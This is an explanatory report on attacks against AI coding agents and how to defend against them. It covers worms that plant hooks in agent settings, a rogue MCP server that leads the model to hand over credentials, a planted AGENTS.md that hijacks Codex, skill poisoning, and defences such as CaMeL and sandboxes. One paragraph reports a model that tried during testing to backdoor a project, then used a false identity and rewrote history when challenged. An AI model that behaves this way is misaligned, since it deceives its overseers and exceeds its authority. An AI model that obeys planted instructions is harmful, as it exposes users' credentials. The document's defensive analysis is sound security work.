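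The start of the chain remains unclear. In *Fireworks AI Breach*, David (2026) reports that Fireworks noticed misuse of its internal credentials on 6 October, 23 days before the attack on the marketplace. By mid-November, the company had not explained how the credentials were stolen. Fireworks links the activity to a group that sells stolen access to language models. Uber and Notion have also traced data thefts to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion led to all three cases.

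### Settings files that contain commands

An attacker who gets code onto a developer's machine can keep it running by changing the settings of tools the developer uses every day. Suppose Ines's assistant installs a package that contains a worm. The worm runs under her account, so it can edit any file she can, including her coding agent's settings file. It copies itself to another folder and adds a hook to the settings file, which makes the agent start the copy whenever a session begins.

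The next day Ines reads a warning about the package and removes it. The package manager deletes the files it installed but leaves the hook and the copy, which it has no record of because the worm created them. When she next opens a session, the harness runs the hook and the worm starts again. Reinstalling a clean version of the package wouldn't help either.

A project can also have its own settings files, stored with its source code. If the worm adds a command to one of these files, every colleague who downloads the project gets the command, including those who never installed the package. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* explains that most of these tools ask only once whether the user trusts a project before they run its commands, and that developers tend to agree without reading. A developer who approved a project when it was clean may therefore get no warning when somebody adds a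 command later.

Three worms of 2026 used settings in this way:

| Worm | Where it left commands or tools | What activated them | Did the model have to go along? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SANDWORM_MODE (February) | MCP settings of four AI tools and editors, and the settings of Git | Using the assistant, or creating or copying a project | Only for thefts through the MCP server |
| Miasma (June) | Project settings for seven tools | Opening a folder, starting a session, installing packages or running tests | Not where a tool ran the command from its settings |
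| ChainDrop (August) | Project settings in every branch it could change | Opening the project in an editor or coding assistant | No |

### Miasma and ChainDrop

SafeDep's main example of Miasma is a single change to a public code project. The change appeared to come from GitHub's own automation and had the title of a routine update, but it added six files. One was the malware, and the other five were settings files for Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, VS Code and npm, which all contained the same short command to start the malware. In other projects the worm did the same with two more package managers, Composer and Bundler. The worm could therefore start on the machines of developers who used different tools.

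The malware searched for credentials to cloud services, npm and GitHub, and posted what it found in public GitHub repositories that the attacker had created. SafeDep counted 121 affected repositories. GitHub's code search doesn't index files larger than about 384 KB, and the malicious file was over 4 MB, so anyone searching GitHub for the worm had to look for the small settings files instead.

SafeDep, which sells tools for checking packages, says that almost nobody reviews the settings files agents load. A reviewer would see only one line that runs a setup script, and many legitimate projects have a similar line.

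ChainDrop spread much further through npm. *The worm you catch by opening a file* (Heaton, 2026) cites a report in The Register that ChainDrop infected 444 packages. Some are small components that most developers use without knowing it, and these together are normally downloaded about two billion times a month, or almost three million times an hour. Those figures don't show how many people received an infected version, but an infected version could reach a great many machines within an hour, even if many of the downloads come from automated jobs.

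The worm put its code only in the archive that npm delivers, not in the source code on GitHub, so a developer who read the source before installing the package would have seen nothing wrong. If the worm found GitHub credentials, it used them to add a settings file to every branch it could change in the victim's projects. The next person who opened one of those projects in VS Code or a coding assistant started the worm on their machine.

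To clean up after ChainDrop, a team therefore has to remove the package and check every branch for unfamiliar settings files, because deleting a file from the main branch leaves the copies in the others. Heaton also advises treating every credential on the machine as stolen and replacing it from a clean computer. If the team keeps its old GitHub tokens, the settings files could be back the next day.

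The model could not block either worm's launch commands, because the harness or editor runs commands from its settings without involving the model. Sandboxing the assistant's own commands might not help if the harness runs its hooks outside the sandbox.

### SANDWORM_MODE's rogue MCP server

SANDWORM_MODE is the earliest of the three. Antipov (2026), in *Заражает Claude, Cursor и VS Code через поддельный MCP-сервер*, reports that the security company Socket found it in February in 19 npm packages from two publishers. Like the others, it stole credentials and used them to infect more packages and projects. It also changed Git's settings so that Git would automatically add malicious commands to projects the developer later created or copied.

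The worm also added a rogue MCP server to the settings of Claude Desktop, Cursor, VS Code and Windsurf, another AI code editor. The server offered a tool that appeared trustworthy but led the assistant to read SSH keys, npm tokens and cloud credentials and hand them over. This part of the attack resembles Invariant Labs' calculator and worked only if the model complied.

The worm's own code could already read the files it requests from the model, but going through the model has advantages for the attacker. The server stays in the settings after the package is gone, and a security program may not flag a coding assistant for opening a file of credentials, because assistants often do so for legitimate reasons.

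CrowdStrike, which sells such security programs, had this problem when it tried to detect the worm. It studied 14 of the worm's activities and got a noticeable signal from nine, but only two of its detection rules were accurate enough to send alerts to customers. Like the worm, build systems and coding assistants run commands, edit files, use credentials and upload code.

On developers' computers, some of the worm's functions also waited 48 to 96 hours before starting, so the 60-second test that Liu and colleagues used on skills would have ended long before they ran. If the worm could neither spread nor send out its data, it permanently overwrote the user's files. Revoking all the stolen credentials while the worm was still running might therefore have triggered the overwriting. It would have been safer to take the machine offline and switch it off before revoking them.

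### When an attacker takes over a session

Attackers can also get in through a developer's active session with an AI assistant. In September 2026 the security company Mandiant described an attacker who hijacked an AI coding session and stole tokens that gave access to GitHub. The Hacker News' *Attacker Hijacks AI Coding Assistant Session, Spreads Shai-Hulud Across About 100 Repositories* (2026) reports that the attacker used the session to spread Shai-Hulud, the family of npm worms that includes ChainDrop.

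The model's judgement could not have stopped the later part of this attack, because a stolen token works without the assistant. It might have helped a little while the attacker still controlled the session. Training against prompt injection teaches a model to give a stranger's text less authority than the user's, but the model can't apply that distinction if the attacker's messages arrive as the user's own.

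Control of a session also lets an attacker deceive the developer. If someone took over Ines's session, her assistant could recommend a poisoned package for her current task, and the recommendation would look like the good advice it had given her before. Trent (2026), in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector*, counts package recommendations among the untrusted content that agents act on, and thinks companies should treat an agent as untrusted code that an adversary can steer. In September, Google warned more broadly that the rapid adoption of AI coding tools has significantly increased the risks in the software supply chain (Coker, 2026, *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*).

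Sometimes the model itself is the attacker. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) reports that the Anthropic model spent 34 hours on the attempt and, when challenged, used a false identity and rewrote the project's history. The model acted on its own judgement, without an outsider misleading it.

### An instruction file in the Downloads folder

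The settings files that the worms changed contain commands for software to run, while an instruction file such as AGENTS.md contains only text, which the model treats as guidance.

In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* described such a file on a customer's computer. The company's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent from installing a known malicious npm package. When the researchers looked for the source of the instruction to install it, they found an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where the agent was working.

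The file was about 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. It told OpenAI's Codex to change its machine-wide settings, connect to an MCP server the attacker chose and install the package. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code*, the install instruction came near the end, as a step for setting up tools before the user's task. If the agent had completed the first two steps, deleting the file would not have undone them, just as removing a worm's package leaves its hook behind.

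Nobody knows how the file got onto the customer's machine. Forever Security points out that a website can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, and can choose its name and contents. Its researchers built a page that did this when a visitor clicked away from it. The attack could have started this way, but their test doesn't show that it did.

A downloaded text file used to be fairly harmless. Operating systems ask for approval before running a program from the internet, but not before an agent reads a text file. Codex ignores an AGENTS.md in folders it doesn't trust, but it trusts the Downloads folder once the user has worked in it. The attack therefore works only if the file is already there when the user starts an agent in that folder.

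The researchers repeated the attack on an isolated machine. In more than 90 per cent of attempts, Codex ran the program named in the file. Most attempts used a harmless program that opened a calculator, but the attacker's original file also worked with the real package. For Claude Code, the researchers wrote a similar file, which nobody has found in a real attack. In about half of the tests, Claude Code changed its settings to connect to the researchers' server instead of Anthropic's, which would give an attacker the user's login token. The two agents had different files and tasks, so the results don't show that Claude Code is safer.

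The model's judgement mattered more here than in any of the worms, because if the model had refused, the package would not have been installed or the settings changed. The success rates are far above the 0.21 per cent that OpenAI reported for planted text in its own test of GPT-6 Astra. Differences in the models and tests may explain part of that gap, but the type of file probably matters too. Isbarov and colleagues found the same pattern in GitHub bots, where the most serious attacks used instruction files because the bots treated them as trusted.

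The number of people at risk is hard to judge. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder, and it recorded more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions there. Its customers are companies, so a company may be counted even if only one employee does this, and most of those folders presumably contain no malicious file. Someone who never starts an agent in that folder avoids this attack, so the claim that everyone who uses both a coding agent and a browser is exposed goes too far. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

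Forever Security also argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md file is working as its designers intended. That is true of the model's behaviour, but the companies could still change the harness so that it doesn't load instruction files from the Downloads folder, or so that it shows the user any new instruction file and asks before following it. Neither change would require the model to recognise an attack.

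## Listing and measuring an agent's entry points

A team needs a list of its agent's entry points because it can't protect the ones it doesn't know about. A list of installed software isn't enough, because much of what reaches an agent is text that nobody installed. For example, Forever Security found the malicious AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, which few people would count as part of a coding agent.

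### An inventory for one assistant

Suppose Ines's assistant now has a browser, her email connector, two MCP servers, three plugins and a package manager. One MCP server is remote and connects to the issue tracker, and the other runs on her laptop and queries a test database. The release-notes plugin contains one skill with no scripts. The formatting plugin contains one hook, which tidies the code after each edit. The payments plugin contains a skill that links to a payment company's online documentation.

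| Entry point | Who can write to it | When it loads | Text or code | Permissions it inherits | How it updates | What verifies it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | Anyone who controls a page the agent opens | When the agent opens the page | Text | The agent's tools | Whenever the owner edits the page | Nothing |
| Email | Anyone with Ines's address | When the agent reads the mailbox | Text | The agent's tools | With every new message | A spam filter |
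| Issue tracker: tool descriptions | The server's operator | At the start of a session | Text | The agent's tools | Whenever the operator likes | Nothing, unless the harness compares hashes |
| Issue tracker: bug reports | Anyone with an account | When the agent reads a report | Text | The agent's tools | With every report or comment | Nothing |
| Database server | Its author and the authors of its packages | At the start of a session | Both | Ines's account for the code, the agent's tools for the text | When Ines installs a new version | A package hash, if she pinned one |
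| Release-notes plugin | Its author | Description on every turn, full text on use | Text | The agent's tools | Through the marketplace | A pinned commit |
| Formatting plugin | Its author | After each edit | Code | Ines's account | Through the marketplace | A pinned commit |
| Payments plugin | Its author and the owner of the linked page | Description on every turn, the rest on use | Text | The agent's tools | The skill through the marketplace, the page at any time | A pinned commit for the skill, nothing for the page |
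| Package manager | The authors of every package, direct or indirect | On installation and when the project runs | Code | Ines's account | New versions within the range the project allows | Hashes in the lock file, if there is one |

A lock file lists the exact version of every package a project uses. The issue tracker has two rows because a trusted company writes its tool descriptions and strangers write its bug reports. A list of connected products would have shown only the company.

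What goes in the plugin rows depends on the product. According to *@skills* (2026), a Claude Code plugin can also contain subagents, which are helper agents that the main one starts. A Codex plugin contains skills, connections to services, or both. Cursor lists skills, plugins and hooks separately, so someone who copies only its plugin list could miss a hook.

None of the listed entry points has permissions of its own. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with the ChatGPT plugins of 2023 and 2024, which could perform only the operations they had declared. The paper also notes that the same skill runs in a sandbox on Anthropic's API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, so Ines has to fill in the permissions column for her own set-up. Even then, she can't easily tell whether a sandbox is strict enough for a skill, because the skill doesn't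 have to state what it needs.

### Weighing damage against effort

Ines can't tell from the inventory which row to deal with first. The computer scientists Pratyusa Manadhata and Jeannette Wing developed a metric for ordinary software that could help. It covers three kinds of resource that an attacker can use. Methods are the parts of a program that take in data from outside or send it out. Channels are connections, such as network ports. Data items are stored files that the program and an attacker can both read or change.

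Each resource contributes its damage potential divided by the effort an attacker needs to reach it:

contribution = damage potential ÷ attacker effort

A method's damage potential depends on the privileges it runs with, and the effort needed to attack it depends on the access rights the attacker must have. When Manadhata and Wing measured two mail servers, they gave a method with full administrator rights a damage score of 5. That method contributed 5 to the total if anyone could reach it without logging in (an effort of 1), and about 1.7, or 5 divided by 3, if the attacker had to log in (an effort of 3). They added up methods, channels and data items separately, so each system gets three totals. One of the mail servers did better on methods and data, and the other on channels.

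For Ines's email and her formatting plugin, we can give a method a damage score of 3 if it can lead to use of the agent's tools and 5 if it runs code under her account. Channels and data items get 1, as in the mail server study. The effort score is 1 for sending an email and 4 for taking over a plugin's repository.

| Resource | Email | Formatting plugin |
|---|---|---|
| Method | Reading mail: 3 ÷ 1 = 3 | The hook: 5 ÷ 4 = 1.25 |
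| Channel | Incoming mail: 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | Updates: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |
| Data item | Stored messages: 1 ÷ 1 = 1 | The plugin's files: 1 ÷ 4 = 0.25 |

On these scores email is the larger problem, because the plugin does more damage but is much harder to reach. But if Ines gives code under her account 15 instead of 5, the hook contributes 3.75 and ranks above reading mail. When Manadhata and Wing compared two file-transfer servers, which one came out worse also depended on how far apart they set the values.

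The metric works better for the formatting plugin than for the email. A hook's privileges are fairly fixed, but the damage from reading mail depends on the agent's other tools. If Ines connects a tool that publishes releases, the damage score should rise for every row that contains text, even though the rows themselves haven't changed. Adding up the rows one at a time doesn't capture how one new tool creates a route from each of them.

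Effort is also hard to score. Anyone can send Ines an email, but the chance that the model follows instructions in it varies widely between tests and can change abruptly when the model is updated. A score based only on access rights would be the same for a model that resists such instructions and one that follows them.

The metric also needs a stable list of resources. Manadhata and Wing found the channels by watching each server run, which worked because these servers opened all their channels at the start. But an MCP server can add a tool mid-session. The scores are still useful for comparing two versions of the same set-up, as long as Ines keeps the scale fixed and rescores the text rows whenever she adds a tool.

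### What skills can do, whatever their purpose

A skill that corrects grammar and one that uploads files both inherit the agent's tools, although the first needs almost none of them. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) measured what skills are equipped to do separately from whether they are malicious. The study covered 3,947 skills from skillsmp and 2,362 from ClawHub, leaving out the most popular and the unused ones.

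A language model read every file in each skill, noted the skill's capabilities and scored it separately for malicious intent and for exposure, meaning how much harm those capabilities could do. An agent then ran all but three of the skills in a sandbox. For most of them, a model from another company judged the record of what happened.

Half of the 6,309 skills showed signs that they could run shell commands. Smaller shares showed signs that they could read files (35 per cent), change files (31 per cent), use the network (31 per cent) or access credentials (13 per cent). Only 338 skills (5.4 per cent) received a malicious or suspicious verdict. Among skills with any sign of a threat, the most common pattern was a hacking tool offered as a skill, which can have legitimate uses.

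| Verdict | Low exposure | Medium | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 3,658 | 1,007 | 745 | 561 |
| Suspicious | 0 | 23 | 75 | 34 |
| Malicious | 0 | 0 | 52 | 154 |

Of the 1,621 skills at the two highest levels, 1,306 had a benign verdict. A skill that puts a website online may well need a cloud key and a network connection, so high exposure isn't a fault. But if somebody takes over that skill's repository, users may see nothing odd when the new version reads the key. A scanner that looks only for malice doesn't warn of this risk.

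A skill's author can list tools in its header, which lets the agent use them without asking the user. Unlike a phone app's permissions, the list doesn't block anything left off it. Of the 6,061 skills with a readable header, only 770 had such a list, and 457 of those lists left out something the skill could do. Another common mistake was listing tools the skill didn't need, which removes confirmation prompts for no benefit. The format has no way to declare access to credentials.

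Running the skills revealed less than reading them. The sandbox recorded shell use for 518 skills, about one in twelve, because a single run covers only some of what a skill can do. Several skills came with a setup script that makes lasting changes to the agent's settings, but no other file mentioned the script, so the test never ran it. Either or both methods flagged threats in 336 skills, but both flagged only 11 of the same skills.

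Three of the five researchers work for Metano Labs, which built the scanner, and nobody outside the company has evaluated it. In 89 repeated scans, the verdict stayed the same 84 per cent of the time. The team read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had rated benign and found no missed threats. It had not finished reviewing the 338 flagged skills, so the share of false alarms is unknown. The capability figures don't depend on those verdicts, but they also come from a model's judgement.

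Pandey and colleagues suggest that registries give priority to skills with dangerous combinations of capabilities. In their sample, 397 skills had access to both credentials and the network, and 628 met all three of Willison's conditions for data theft. They consider these groups small enough to read by hand, which is true for this sample. But the 628 skills are a tenth of the sample, and the same share of a registry with 50,000 skills would be 5,000.

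### Flaws that honest authors leave

A skill that isn't malicious can still contain a mistake that lets an attacker in. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (November 2026), Li, Guo and colleagues looked for such mistakes in all 48,682 skills that were on ClawHub in March. They used automatic tools to find candidates and reviewed 3,428 of these by hand.

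The tools could work out exact package versions for 3,128 skills, and 1,555 of these (49.6 per cent) used at least one version with a published flaw. These 1,555 skills are 3.2 per cent of the whole registry, since most skills list no packages. In 78.3 per cent of the affected skills, at least one flaw was already public when the author published the skill. Six months later, authors had removed the flawed version in only 1.7 per cent of the cases that the researchers could check.

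To exploit one of these flaws, an attacker has to get outside text into the faulty function, which was possible in only 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0 per cent). Many skills listed a package but never loaded it, or loaded it but never used the faulty part.

Mistakes in a skill's own code were rarer but much easier to exploit. The researchers confirmed 315 skills in which text supplied by the agent could run as a command or as program code. One sends extracts from an e-book to a language model, then runs the short program the model writes to find the chapters. An attacker can hide an instruction in the book that makes the model add harmful code. In a sandbox, 21 of 22 attacks on flaws in skills' own code succeeded, compared with none of 14 on flawed packages.

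Li and colleagues also tested 200 flagged skills with a live agent that read planted text. The agent ran the attacker's command with 97 of them (48.5 per cent), but in 95 of those cases the fault was in how the agent started the skill. For example, an agent might take a city name from an email, put it into the command line that starts a travel skill, and pass that to the shell, the program that carries out typed commands. If the "city" contains text that the shell interprets as a command, the shell runs it before the skill starts.

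When the researchers repeated the 97 attacks with the shell, 92 worked again. They also repeated them with a tool that starts programs directly, without a shell, so the planted text reached the skill as ordinary text. Only 10 attacks then worked, all through flaws in the skills themselves. Changing the harness therefore stopped most of the attacks without any repairs to the skills.

The agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model, so 48.5 per cent is a poor guide to current agents. The difference between the two tools should apply to them better, because it comes from how shells treat text. Recording how her agent starts programs would be more useful to Ines than collecting every warning about an old package. Li and colleagues likewise advise registries to deal with flaws in skills' own code before warnings about packages.

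### Bills of materials for agents

Many software producers already keep part of such an inventory as a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a program. In 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and 17 other organisations published new minimum contents for these lists. TechInformed's *SBOM guidance adds detail but no test for missing components* reports that the number of fields rose from seven to 17, and that the new fields include component hashes and digital signatures. The guidance covers AI systems but is not legally binding.

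CycloneDX, from the software security organisation OWASP, is a common format. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of materials specification* (2025) covers software, hardware, services, known flaws and machine-learning models. The format works well for a package, but Ines's database server also supplies text that the model reads. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) therefore proposes that an entry for an MCP server include the names, descriptions and inputs of its tools.

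Researchers have proposed several broader lists:

| Proposal | What it adds to an ordinary bill of materials |
|---|---|
| Chu's agent bill of materials | The model, system prompt, initial memory and connected MCP servers, with each server's permissions and signature |
| *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) | Each skill's hash, declared permissions, dependencies, trust score and known flaws |
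| *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) | The agent's owner, memory, approval steps, links to other agents, and logs |
| *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) | For each run, which installed skills the agent could see and which it used |

They would answer different questions for Ines's company. If a credential leaked on a Tuesday, a record of each run could show whether the payments skill was active that day. *AgentRiskBOM* makes it easy to compare two versions of an agent, so a reviewer could notice if somebody had removed an approval step. The paper doesn't assume that the list alone will prevent attacks. A field for declared permissions is less promising, because Pandey and colleagues found that most skills declare nothing and most declarations are incomplete.

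OWASP's draft *AgBOM with CycloneDX* gives an example entry for a finance agent that lists its model, its memory store and two tools. The entry for web search records that the tool logs in with an API key and has read-only access.

OWASP's *CycloneDX v2.0 coming soon* announces a larger revision for autumn 2026. The new version will list what an agent may do separately from what it has been observed doing, so mismatches would be easy to find. OWASP suggests that the agent could record its own behaviour for an assessor to verify. Verification would be essential, because an attacker who controls an agent could make it write a false record.

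### What Agent Plugins 1.0 records

Until this summer, developers had to package a plugin separately for each agent they wanted to support. GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) describes a common format that GitHub published on 6 August with Microsoft, OpenAI, AWS, Vercel and Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Google joined as a maintainer the same day.

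In the Agent Plugins specification, a plugin is a folder with a file called plugin.json, which must include the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows. The file can also include the plugin's own version, a description, an author, web addresses, a licence and search terms. Skills always go in one folder and MCP settings in one file, so an inventory program can find them without running the plugin.

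The format has no field for permissions, hashes or signatures, and anyone can type in any author name. The MCP settings include the program to start or the web address to contact, but not the tools the server offers. In one of the specification's examples, the program is npx, an npm command that can download a package and run it. A hash of the plugin's files doesn't cover what npx downloads, just as it doesn't cover a linked page.

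The standard also leaves out hooks, because agents still handle them too differently. A developer can put hooks in a folder for one agent, and other agents ignore it. A program that listed only the standard components would therefore find nothing in Ines's formatting plugin, even though its hook runs code under her account after every edit.

Agents that follow the standard must refuse plugin files whose paths lead outside the plugin's folder, but the specification warns that this doesn't sandbox the plugin's programs. Each plugin with a local MCP server also gets a data folder, where it can keep installed packages and generated code. The agent must preserve this folder when the plugin updates, so a malicious version could leave altered code there for a later, clean version to run. A clean-up would therefore have to include the data folder.

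The standard leaves permissions and installation to each agent's developer. In *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, Google supports this choice because a code editor and a company-wide platform have different duties to their users. But the same plugin may need approval in one product and not in another, so anyone compiling an inventory can't copy the permissions from the plugin's files.

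### What an inventory leaves out

Ines's inventory can include the address of the payment company's documentation, but not what the page will contain next month. Giving each linked page its own row would at least show who controls it. Pandey and colleagues checked the addresses of the packages that skills relied on and found 75 skills that pointed to a host an outsider might be able to take over. They checked only that each package existed, so an attacker's lookalike package would have passed.

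Tools can also appear while the agent is running. If the issue tracker's operator adds a tool on Tuesday, Monday's inventory won't include it. A record of each run would list the tool, but Ines might read that record only after the agent had used it.

Packages install other packages, often ones the skill's author didn't choose. Only 22.8 per cent of the flawed versions that Li and colleagues' tools flagged were ones an author had specified exactly. The rest came from indirect dependencies or from package names without an exact version. Among skills that used npm packages, 69.6 per cent had no lock file, so two people who install the same skill a week apart may get different code.

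Some installation steps appear only in a skill's prose. Li and colleagues estimate that 910 skills on ClawHub had risky installation steps in their main instruction file, such as downloading a script and immediately running it, compared with about 40 that had them in an installation script. An inventory program that reads only package lists and scripts would miss most of these.

Finally, some agents work out what helped them in several successful tasks and save it as a skill. *SkillPoison* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to corrupt this process using only genuine successes. Suppose Ines's assistant repaired several failed builds by deleting a folder of temporary files, which was the right fix each time. An attacker selects those tasks for the agent to learn from and adds notes that credit the deletion with the success. The agent may then write a skill that recommends deleting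 the folder whenever a build fails, even in a project that keeps its only copy of some data there.

The researchers report a success rate of 95.71 per cent. They also tried two earlier attacks, which put the harmful behaviour directly into the records, and only 3 of 36 attempts fully worked. But the new attack assumes that the attacker can choose which tasks the agent learns from and add notes to them. A stranger who can only email Ines couldn't normally do that, though somebody who could write to task records that several agents share might be able to.

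A skill of this kind has no outside author and never passed through a registry. To judge whether its advice is sound, a reviewer would need to see the tasks it came from and who selected them, so the inventory should link to those records.

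## Limiting what can enter and what it can reach

For each row of her inventory, Ines can try to keep hostile text and code out, or limit what they can reach once they are in. For some rows she can only do the second, because an assistant that answers customers' email has to read strangers' messages. Training and filters make the model less likely to follow a stranger's instructions, but she also needs limits that hold when it follows them.

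### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL ("Capabilities for Machine Learning"), a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the model that decides what to do. This protection doesn't depend on a model recognising malicious instructions.

Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, give the example of an agent that has to find Bob's email address in a chat channel and tell him about a meeting at 3 p.m. Before any tool runs, a planning model reads only the user's request and writes the whole program, which reads the channel, extracts Bob's address, and sends him the message.

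An interpreter, which is ordinary software, then runs the program. At the second step, it gives the channel's messages to a separate quarantined model, which has no tools and can only return a value, in this case an address. The interpreter labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a small piece of ordinary code that checks the labels and allows or refuses the call.

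Suppose a stranger posts a message telling AI assistants to delete the company's files. Even if the message influences the quarantined model, that model has no tool for deleting anything, and no step in the program does so. The stranger could still get that model to return the wrong address for Bob. A policy can prevent this by blocking mail to any address from an untrusted source. But the policy checks only where an address came from, not whether it is correct, so it also blocks mail to Bob's real address, which comes from the same channel.

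### What CaMeL blocks and what it costs

Researchers usually test CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker goals in four settings: an office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks and that agents completed about as many tasks as they did without it. In later reruns, CaMeL also stopped nearly all the attacks, but the drop in completed tasks was much larger.

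In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands reran CaMeL three times on each of the 16 banking tasks with two models. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a run on all four settings.

| Test of CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Banking, policies off | 67% with GPT-5.2, 71% with MiMo-v2.5 | 5 of 622 |
| Banking, policies on | 37.5% with either model | 0 of 588 |
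| All four settings, *SecureClaw* run | 30% | 0 of 629 |

Both teams were comparing CaMeL with their own designs, and some of the banking runs under attack didn't finish. Still, turning on the policies nearly halved the number of completed tasks.

Few attacks succeeded even without policies because most needed a step that the program would never contain. Garby and colleagues put 97 of the 144 task-attack combinations in this group. For example, an attacker can't get the agent to transfer money if the user only asked for a summary of recent transactions. In one exception, the task was to read a file and follow its instructions exactly. The planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, which let the file's author choose among them.

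The other 47 combinations need policies because the program already contains a step the attacker can misuse. Only three attacks of this kind succeeded with the policies off. AgentDojo's attackers don't adapt to the defence, so these figures may make the policies seem less worth their burden than they are. An attacker who knew about CaMeL would concentrate on the values passed to those steps.

Garby and colleagues also found ways for secrets to leak past the labels. CaMeL marks a value as secret when a step that depends on a secret changes it. If the program skips that step, the value keeps its public label, even though someone who sees that it hasn't changed can learn something about the secret. Similarly, if Ines had agreed to phone a colleague only if a deal fell through, he could infer from her silence that it hadn't.

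### Improvements to CaMeL in 2026

Garby and colleagues built Randori, an agent that tracks such flows more strictly. It first tests its program on an artificial copy of the task, where mistakes do no harm. The planning model can also approve the use of particular untrusted data before it reads any. With GPT-5.2, Randori completed 75 per cent of the banking runs with its checks on. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded. In both, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill described in a text file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. A check on the data's origin can't distinguish a genuine bill from a forged one in the same file. Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, and nobody has yet reported results for it outside banking.

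Nikolaou and colleagues' software checks the program before any tool runs. If a company requires approval before an agent disconnects a computer from the network, the software looks for any path through the program that skips the approval. It sends any such path to the planning model so the model can repair the program. CaMeL alone would detect the problem only when it reached the forbidden step, perhaps after a long and costly analysis.

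Protecting each agent separately isn't enough when agents give each other work. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked a team of three CaMeL agents to send a colleague a Slack message summarizing job applicants. The applicant database contained a planted instruction to email the applicant data to an outsider. The first two agents handled this text as data. But the coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the third agent. That agent's planning model treated the request as its user's instructions and added a step that sent the email.

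The researchers' fix splits each request into an instruction, which may not depend on any tool's output, and a set of values that the receiving planner can't see. On a version of AgentDojo for teams of agents, attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 per cent with CaMeL in each agent, and never with the fix. Most of the successful attacks without CaMeL were against two older models. Without CaMeL, the rate was 1.5 per cent for Claude Fable 5 and zero for GPT-5.5, though Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might succeed more often.

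On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 for those two newer models. The repair lowered the newer models' rate by less than one further point. No policies were enabled, so the drop comes from planning in advance. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds something unexpected, but a CaMeL agent can only follow branches already in its plan.

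This is even harder for agents that operate a screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write many branches in advance, such as what to do if a cookie banner appears. Their agent kept up to 57 per cent of the performance of leading models. An attacker can't add steps to the agent's program but can choose which existing branch it follows, for example by making an advertisement look like a cookie banner so that the agent clicks it.

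CaMeL also trusts some text completely. Its planner reads tool descriptions, so the false description in the WhatsApp demonstration could have influenced the program the planner writes. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists trust in the initial prompt as one of the design's gaps and manipulated output as another. Manipulated output would matter in an attack like EchoLeak, because a quarantined model that reads a stranger's email alongside a confidential file can put a harmful link in its answer without calling a tool.

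### Meta's Agents Rule of Two

Meta's rule, published in October 2025, is much easier to apply. Meta advises that within one session an agent should have no more than two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy input.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should not work without supervision. Ines's email assistant has all three. She could remove one by letting it read mail only from people she trusts, keeping it away from real data, or letting it send mail only to trusted recipients or after she has checked the draft. The last option is probably the only one that leaves her with a useful assistant.

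Willison at first welcomed the rule but later objected that Meta's diagram marked the combination of A and C as "safe". He argued that an agent with untrusted input and the ability to change things can do harm even without private data. One of the rule's creators agreed, and Meta changed the diagram. The creator explained that the rule is a minimum for preventing the worst results of prompt injection and doesn't make an agent safe.

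A reviewer could easily have decided that Cline's triage bot had only A and C, because the route to the release credentials went through a shared cache that few people would have considered a sensitive system.

The rule also applies to a single agent in a single session. *Taming AI Agents with seL4* (2026) describes how a team of agents can break the rule even when each agent follows it. One agent reads email from outside, another reads private records, and both pass text to a third that can make payments. The paper's version of the rule flags any agent that can change state if both untrusted text and private data can reach it through other agents. Poisoned memory can similarly break the rule across sessions.

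### Sandboxes and network limits

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses a program can reach, whatever the model outputs. The best evidence for sandboxes here is Qu and colleagues' tests of poisoned skills, in which one model carried out far more attacks without the software's limits.

Many users don't have a sandbox switched on. The security company Sophos reports that users have to turn on the sandboxes in Claude Code and OpenClaw themselves. OpenClaw's documentation describes its sandbox as "not a perfect security boundary". Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing safe but high-maintenance, since each new capability needs configuring.

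A sandbox also protects only against what runs inside it, and Codex's sandbox doesn't cover MCP servers. A separate program leaves fewer gaps if it restricts the whole agent process from the moment it starts, as one tool described by Sophos does. Attackers sometimes break out of a sandbox, as Worty and Madder did in their attack on the Codex repository.

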